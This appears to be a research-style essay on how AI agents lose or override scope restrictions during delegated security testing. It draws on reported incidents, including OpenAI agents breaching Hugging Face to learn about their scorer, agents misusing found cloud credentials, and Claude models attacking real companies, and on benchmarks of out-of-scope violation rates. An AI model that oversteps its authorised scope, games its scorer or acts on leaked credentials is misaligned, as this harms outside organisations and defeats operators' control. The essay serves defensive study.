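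METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their behaviour was unintended. But it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so we can't infer what share of the 700 knew. The agents that wrote down that their behaviour was unintended had the restriction, understood it and overrode it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

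The investigators had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
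| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. If the classifications are roughly right, most agents joined for reasons connected with their own tasks, and only about a quarter joined because of anything like delegation.

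### Delegation among peers

The 1,200 agents started with no orchestrator, but one of them became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, so the assignments formed something like a tree. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that came from this coordinator, directly or through others.

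The coordinator had itself taken over from the agent that set up the board, with the same task but a larger budget. It asked for that agent's notes and got a file of findings and current projects. This was a proper handoff, and the coordinator trusted it enough to decide it didn't need to inspect some code its predecessor had already inspected.

When the notes arrived, the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the specified weakness. An accompanying message said this was not enough, because the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they had. The coordinator set hundreds of agents to work on getting around the supposed check, and METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about the scorer.

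Before the handoff, agents had already picked up this belief from a published paper about the test, and OpenAI's own instructions supported it. But the handoff message stated it as fact, much as Zeng's relay agents passed on a wrong name.

This handoff is a poor example of specification loss, although it arguably also weakened a restriction. OpenAI's instruction was to use only the specified weakness, but the message presented this as a feature of the scorer, which makes it sound like an obstacle. Sun and colleagues would probably call that a fact that stayed available but lost its force. However, the recipient had the instruction in its own task, and its predecessor had been looking for ways around the rule before writing to anyone.

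The published assignments are short. One specifies which part of a project an agent should take, which parts to avoid because others have them, and where to report. These are the kind of task boundaries Anthropic recommends for research subagents, and they don't repeat OpenAI's limits.

The agents did develop restrictions of their own, by sending messages that told others to hold off or vetoed a plan. Some of these plain instructions worked, even though the agents were breaking into a company at the time. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent seems to have dropped the idea.

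Other restrictions did not work as well. One agent obeyed a hold but noted that many others were violating it. Another announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

In the most interesting case of a missing restriction, an agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service. In METR's paraphrase, it noted that there were no holds and that the board had not prohibited using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It apparently took this as permission to find out what the credentials gave access to. The agent had still received OpenAI's original limits, but it was now looking to its peers for the rules. A subagent whose brief doesn't mention the payroll server could reason the same way.

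The models' training may instead explain why they gave so much weight to assignments from strangers. A researcher told the investigators that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions from a legitimate colleague. Nobody has tested this explanation for the incident, because it was outside the agreed scope of the investigation.

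The investigation itself relied on delegation. Its three members had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents that often managed nested trees of subagents. One agent summarised an episode in which an attacker had submitted malicious changes under an innocuous description, but didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another missed a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. In both cases, information was lost on its way up to the investigators, which is a reason to treat the report's counts as approximate.

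Warnings also failed to pass between people. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board around May 26, more than six weeks before the attack. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an evaluation in which agents were using such a board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered.

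### Instructions that were wrong from the start

The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to review its own security evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, four of which affected the same organisation.

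In each run, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines had internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look, so there was no restriction for an agent to lose at a handoff. Anthropic describes no delegation between agents in these runs, and therefore no handoffs.

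Information did go missing earlier, between two organisations. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

The three models reacted differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
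- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it reasoned that this would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic says the models that continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the exercise. Its description of the four Opus runs supports this explanation for only two of them. The company is rightly cautious about the newest model's apparent improvement, because the tasks differed and the comparison was not controlled.

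Anthropic also thinks a prompt that clearly listed the systems in and out of scope would probably have prevented the incidents. This seems likely for the models that believed they were in a simulation. It is less certain for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real company, though it had no explicit rule against doing so. OpenAI's agents had been told which approach to use, and some of them targeted Hugging Face knowing it was out of scope. A written limit is worth having, but developers can't assume it will be enough.

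### The missing per-handoff rate

None of these records gives a per-handoff rate for lost restrictions in an intrusion. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a rate of break-ins per evaluation run, and it depends on how many of those runs had the faulty setup. The figure of 700 attackers among 1,200 agents is the share of agents that attacked, and most of those attackers seem to have had motives of their own. The 220 experiments in *VulnBot* mostly concern forgotten findings rather than lost restrictions.

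For GTG-1002, calculating the rate would require the operators' own instructions, and Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude.

The material from the Hugging Face breach is more promising. The investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and they classified 3,810 messages from the main week as coordination. Someone with access to the transcripts could follow each hold or veto from agent to agent and count how often it was dropped, softened or ignored. This would measure how well the agents preserved their own rules, but not the loss of OpenAI's limits at handoffs, because every agent had received those limits directly.

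## The argument from lost restrictions to out-of-scope intrusion

None of these records shows an agent breaking into a forbidden system because a handoff dropped the prohibition. One can still argue that it will happen, or that it already happens unnoticed. The argument needs five premises:

1. The operator set a restriction, and the orchestrator had it.
2. Subagents learn of the restriction only through their briefs.
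3. Handoffs lose it often enough to matter.
4. Nothing later restores or enforces it.
5. A subagent that lacks it comes across a forbidden target and acts on it.

If all five conditions hold in the same run, an out-of-scope intrusion follows. Experiments support several of them, but each study tests only one or two and fixes the others by design, so the full argument is an inference.

### Operators who set no limits

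Authorised tests usually have limits. In the university trial described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the agents' prompt listed the permitted ranges of network addresses and prohibited testing anything outside them. It also supplied login details, with a note to use them only within those ranges. An orchestrator that passed on the login details without the note would have given another agent access without the restriction on its use.

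But many operators set no limits, so none can be lost at a handoff. The GTG-1002 campaign, for example, had no authorised scope. Evaluators also leave limits out. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, but had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It says the need for such an instruction had not been clear with earlier models.

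The argument therefore applies only to operators who want a limit kept. That includes security firms and evaluators who write their limits down. It might also include some spies and criminals, who could have reasons to avoid certain systems, but this is a guess.

### Restrictions that bypass the brief

In many systems, subagents depend on their briefs and any accompanying files. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes one such system, whose agents translate mathematics into a form that a computer can check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a security problem that can result. The orchestrator gives a subagent a partial description of the task, and the subagent then acts with credentials that identify the software but not the user. The system it contacts can confirm that the credentials are valid, but not that the user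 authorised this particular action.

Designers can avoid losing restrictions at handoffs, though. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for security-testing agents, bans subagents and has the agent treat the prompt as its declaration of scope. Software can also copy the operator's restrictions into every subagent's brief, or give each subagent the whole conversation.

These are good solutions where designers use them. *ATOBench* limits each test to one declared website address and the pages under it, so a single agent can reasonably do the whole job. Operators have more reason to delegate on a large network. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the default settings let Claude decide on its own to start a fork, which inherits the whole conversation. Whether a subagent sees the prohibition may then depend on whether the main agent chooses a fork or an ordinary subagent. The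 handbook also recommends that every brief specify which tools and actions are allowed and when to stop and report uncertainty. An orchestrator that followed this advice would pass on more of the limits than one that followed Anthropic's shorter list for research subagents.

Copying the text still protects the payroll server better than it protects suppliers' property, because a subagent can't learn from the text who owns a machine it has just found.

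### Models that lose almost nothing

The best evidence against a high rate of loss comes from strong models. Zeng found nearly perfect copying over six hops. In one of Sun and colleagues' validation tests, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off weakened only 2 of 68 restrictions and never took a forbidden action. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports that when an orchestrator had a subagent read a store of records for it, and both were the same strong model, the error rate matched that of the model working alone. The harm came from using a weaker model to read records that included planted falsehoods.

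These results make it hard to claim that every handoff is lossy. They don't show whether restrictions survive handoffs during intrusions, because Zeng's agents only had to copy, and the agents in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* reported facts upwards instead of passing prohibitions down. Operators also have a reason to use cheaper models as subagents. If an orchestrator briefs five subagents and each of them briefs five more, the subagents write 25 of the 30 briefs, so the orchestrator's skill protects only the first layer.

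A strong model's settings may matter too. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 weakened 12 of 68 restrictions and took a forbidden action in 12 episodes. Liu found that 19% to 48% of what a model gained from its history did not pass through the notes, with no sign that a stronger model removes the loss. But Liu's finding applies to things agents discover, such as who owns a machine, not to a prohibition the firm stated at the start.

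Material loss is therefore plausible for teams that mix strong and weak models, but it remains unproven for teams that use only the strongest models.

### Barriers that don't depend on the brief

A damaged brief does no harm if something else stops the agent from acting on it. In the replays by Sun and colleagues, an instruction to check for authorisation prevented nearly all forbidden actions, even though the handoff remained damaged. Software can restrict an agent more firmly than an instruction can. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of programming agents and found five that can start subagents. One of them, OpenCode, gives each type of subagent its own tool permissions, which the paper describes as enforced by the surrounding software.

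Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber recommends the same approach in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. He advises firms to put limits in the systems an agent connects to, as well as in its instructions, and to require human approval for anything irreversible.

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a separate model that checks each machine agents find during a test against the written scope. If the model is unsure, a person decides. This check would catch an unlisted machine even if the subagent's brief had omitted the rule about asking first.

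Operators don't always install these barriers. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in the one that went wrong. Its general security monitoring noticed suspicious traffic only after the fact. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project, and a volunteer or employee of that project, not of AISI, stopped it. AISI says that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

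Permissions can also fail separately from the brief. The Claude Code handbook warns that some of the main agent's permission modes override a subagent's own mode, including "auto", the default for interactive sessions. A developer might therefore give a subagent stricter settings that have no effect. In the mathematics project, parallel subagents were supposed to edit different files, but this was a convention that the software did not enforce.

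A well-configured network block can stop a subagent from connecting directly to the payroll server or a supplier's payment machine, but it doesn't block every indirect route. If the subagent changes something on the firm's own shop server, the effects may still reach the supplier through the shop's normal payment connection.

Still, a careful firm can make this premise false more easily than the others. If the firm blocks every address outside its list, a missing sentence about the payroll server hardly matters. The argument is strongest where an operator relies only on written instructions to enforce the limit.

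### Meeting a forbidden target and acting on it

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent does once its restrictions are gone. They gave five models simulated jobs, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset, and independently varied how urgent the job was, whether the agent's context still contained its restrictions, and whether the simulation offered a forbidden action. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed, and they counted a forbidden action as a violation only if it had an effect.

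| Restrictions in the agent's context | Forbidden action available | Violations (of 300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The researchers then tested agents on ten new kinds of job. Each job involved urgency and a forbidden action, and the context left out the restrictions. Agents violated the restrictions in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers put the restrictions back and changed nothing else, the rate fell to zero. Shortening the context did not change the rate as long as the restrictions stayed in.

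These results are strong evidence that losing a restriction can cause a violation. They don't show how often handoffs lose one, because each run had a single agent and the researchers removed the restrictions deliberately. The violation rate also varied widely by model and job. Across the ten new jobs, one model committed violations in 30% of runs and another in 92%. Agents modified live software without approval in every run of one job and granted someone privileged access in 20% of runs of another.

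Urgency mattered less than one might expect. Without restrictions and with a forbidden action available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%.

Even if a restriction is lost, an agent may never meet a forbidden target. Ying and colleagues placed one in the agent's path, but most of the firm's subagents might finish their work without coming near the payroll server. Still, an intrusion is partly a search for connections, so a successful subagent seems likely to reach machines that nobody mentioned at the start. We can't tell from this reasoning how often that would happen.

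The Hugging Face breach is one example. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* points out that the company was a shortcut for the agents, not their ultimate target. A single well-known incident can't show how common this is.

### How intrusion differs from coding and mathematics

Much of the material behind MAST comes from coding and mathematics. A lost restriction probably matters more in an intrusion than in those tasks, although the evidence for this is uneven.

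In a coding task such as writing a chess program, the agents create most of what they work on, whereas in a security test they keep finding things that belong to someone. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* treats the discovery of new web addresses and services as a normal part of a test, and calls drifting out of scope "a common failure mode", though this is an impression rather than a count. The discovery itself is well established, and it makes briefs harder to write because an orchestrator that includes only the restrictions relevant to each part of the job has to judge relevance before anyone knows what the subagent will find. This may increase how often restrictions are lost, but that is an inference.

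Mistakes in an intrusion also affect people outside the project. If a subagent in the mathematics project edits the wrong file, the owners can correct it and nobody else need notice. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected. It also describes a Meta model that changed another company's internal systems during a misconfigured test. A reviewer can send back a program that is missing a chess rule but can't undo a break-in. This difference is one of degree, because a coding agent with access to a live database can also destroy real data.

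The last difference is in how people measure success, and here the evidence is good. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing security benchmarks such as Cybench and BountyBench score whether an agent completes its task, but not whether it would stay within a limit. In each of *ScopeBench*'s 30 tasks, a single agent has to find a hidden code that it can get only by breaking a stated restriction. In one task, the client asks whether an ordinary account can read a confidential support ticket and forbids changing the ticket's owner, but the account can't read the ticket without that change.

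In 227 of the 1,440 runs with a stated limit, the agents handed in the code. An ordinary benchmark would have counted these runs as successes, although every one was a violation. A language-model judge found another 331 runs in which the agent crossed the boundary but did not hand in the code. Checking only the final answers would have missed these runs, which made up 59% of the violations.

An agent can raise its score in a security test by ignoring a prohibition, whereas leaving out a required feature in a coding task normally lowers the score. A developer who compares orchestrators by their results might therefore choose one that loses restrictions, and see no sign of the loss.

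### An estimate for 25 subagents

Take the same tree, with five subagents that each brief five more, and look only at the 25 in the bottom layer. The Claude Code handbook gives a default limit of twenty subagents running at once, so a team of this size isn't far-fetched. If each handoff keeps a restriction with probability $q$, the expected number of these subagents without it is

$$25(1-q^2)$$

which is 0.5 at $q = 0.99$ and 10.9 at $q = 0.75$. Both values of $q$ are only illustrations.

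To get from missing restrictions to trespasses, let $m$ be the chance that a subagent without the restriction meets a forbidden target, and $a$ the chance that it acts on one it meets. The expected number of trespasses by such subagents is

$$T = 25(1-q^2)\,m\,a$$

In the handoff experiments by Sun and colleagues, forbidden actions ranged from 0% to a little over 80%, depending on the condition. The averages of 55% and 62% in *The Missing Boundary* fall within that range, though some models and tasks went higher. There is no measured value of $m$ at all. The table uses $a = 0.55$ and three invented values of $m$:

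| Chance of meeting a forbidden target | Expected trespasses at $q = 0.99$ | Expected trespasses at $q = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.006 |
| 4% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 3.0 |

The middle row gives the same result as one subagent that is certain to encounter the payroll server, since 4% of 25 is one. The results range from about one trespass in 3,700 runs to three per run.

Over these values, $q$ changes the result by a factor of 22, while $m$, the chance of meeting a forbidden target, changes it by a factor of 500, mainly because we know so little about $m$. It depends on the network as well as the agents. It might be close to zero at a firm whose payroll server has no connection to its websites, and very high at a firm that runs everything on a few shared machines.

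The chance of acting could matter even more in a particular case, because the whole product is zero if the model never acts without explicit permission. But a developer can test the model for that beforehand. Estimating $m$ would require records from similar networks showing how often testers had a chance to touch something forbidden.

Multiplying the parts might not give an accurate result even if the value for each were accurate. The experimental rates come from different models and different kinds of damage to the restriction. The parts may also depend on one another. If an orchestrator omits the payroll rule mainly from briefs for subagents working far from the payroll server, the agents without the rule will be the ones least likely to need it. If it omits the rule from every brief because no subagent is assigned to payroll, the subagent examining the staff portal will also lack it.

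A single figure for the risk would depend mostly on the value chosen for $m$. Comparing changes within one firm is a more defensible use of the formula. For example, halving $m$ by separating the payroll server from the staff portal halves the expected number of trespasses, whatever the other values are.

### Known limits and faulty specifications

Agents also go out of scope when no handoff has lost the restriction. In *ScopeBench*, the limit was in the agent's own prompt, and the eight models still crossed it in 13% to 66% of runs. Phrasing the limit as a formal set of rules instead of a casual message made no significant difference overall. Greater ability did not mean more frequent violations. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more of the unrestricted tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but crossed the limit in 30% of runs, compared with 66% for Sonnet.

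These rates are probably higher than a firm would see. Caldwell and colleagues gave the agents no permitted way to succeed, and their figures include attempts that the target blocked. Human reviewers in a blinded check of 100 runs also found that the judge had reported some violations that hadn't occurred, but had missed none.

Some of these agents appear to have overlooked the restriction rather than deliberately overridden it. In 46 runs, an agent obtained the code but never handed it in. Caldwell and colleagues describe agents that realised only afterwards that they had gone out of scope, then looked for a permitted solution until they ran out of turns.

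Dead ends may be an important cause of violations by agents that still have their restrictions. The published breakdown of the results in *The Missing Boundary* implies that all 28 violations with the restrictions intact came from a single job, in which an agent had to recover a file. Two of the five models broke the limit in all 10 of their runs of that job, a third did so in 8 of 10, and the other two never did. Ying and colleagues label this job "path exhaustion", which suggests that the agent ran out of permitted routes that worked. In the other five jobs, agents with intact restrictions committed no violations in 250 runs.

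The July attack on Hugging Face fits the same pattern. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* says that, according to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. It also says that a few agents refused to join the attack, so the restriction had some effect on at least those agents.

Whether trespasses come mostly from lost or overridden restrictions depends on $q$, the probability that a handoff preserves the restriction. Suppose an agent facing a forbidden target acts 9.3% of the time with the restriction and 55% of the time without it, as in the first experiment by Ying and colleagues. Over two handoffs, agents that still had the restriction would commit 89% of the trespasses at $q = 0.99$, but only 18% at $q = 0.75$. Agents with and without the restriction would commit equal numbers of trespasses if each handoff lost it about 7.5% of the time.

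If the agents always have a workable permitted route, the other five jobs suggest the 9.3% could be close to zero. Nearly all trespasses would then come from agents without the restriction. A firm that gives its agents solvable tasks should therefore expect fewer trespasses overall but worry relatively more about lost restrictions.

Operators can also get the specification wrong from the start. Tom's Guide reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced their incidents to misconfigured tests that left the models connected to the internet. The misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why it continued after reaching one.

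Some incidents have more than one cause. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Alan Woodward on the agent: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He said this in July, before METR reported that the instructions had limited each agent to one specified weakness. The agents broke that rule, but OpenAI had also given many of them a task they couldn't complete without breaking it. The causes were also mixed in AISI's runs. In some, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went out of scope.

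To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the operator's original instructions, the subagent's exact input just before the action, and a way to run that step again:

| Cause | Operator's instructions | Subagent's input | Likely result of adding a clear restriction and re-running the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff loss | Include the restriction | Omits or softens it | The agent stays away |
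| Known limit overridden | Include the restriction | Includes it in full | The agent goes ahead again |
| Specification wrong from the start | Omit the restriction or misdescribe the situation | Has the same fault | The agent stays away |

Re-running the step with the restriction added can't distinguish a handoff loss from a faulty specification, because the addition should help in both cases. Checking the operator's instructions settles that question, and should also show whether the task was possible within its limits. An agent that has no permitted way to finish may cross a boundary it would otherwise respect.

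A controlled experiment could measure how many trespasses result from restrictions lost at handoffs. Researchers could build a network with a forbidden machine that agents are likely to find, and give every orchestrator the same restriction. The orchestrator would write its briefs freely in half the runs, while software would add the operator's exact words to every brief in the other half. The difference in trespasses between the two halves would show how many the handoffs caused. Any trespasses in the second half would come from agents that had the restriction and overlooked or overrode it. Ying and colleagues have made a similar comparison for one agent and a deliberate omission, and Caldwell and colleagues have built security tasks that could serve as the setting. The experiment would still need orchestrators that write their own briefs, and tasks that agents can complete without crossing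 the boundary.
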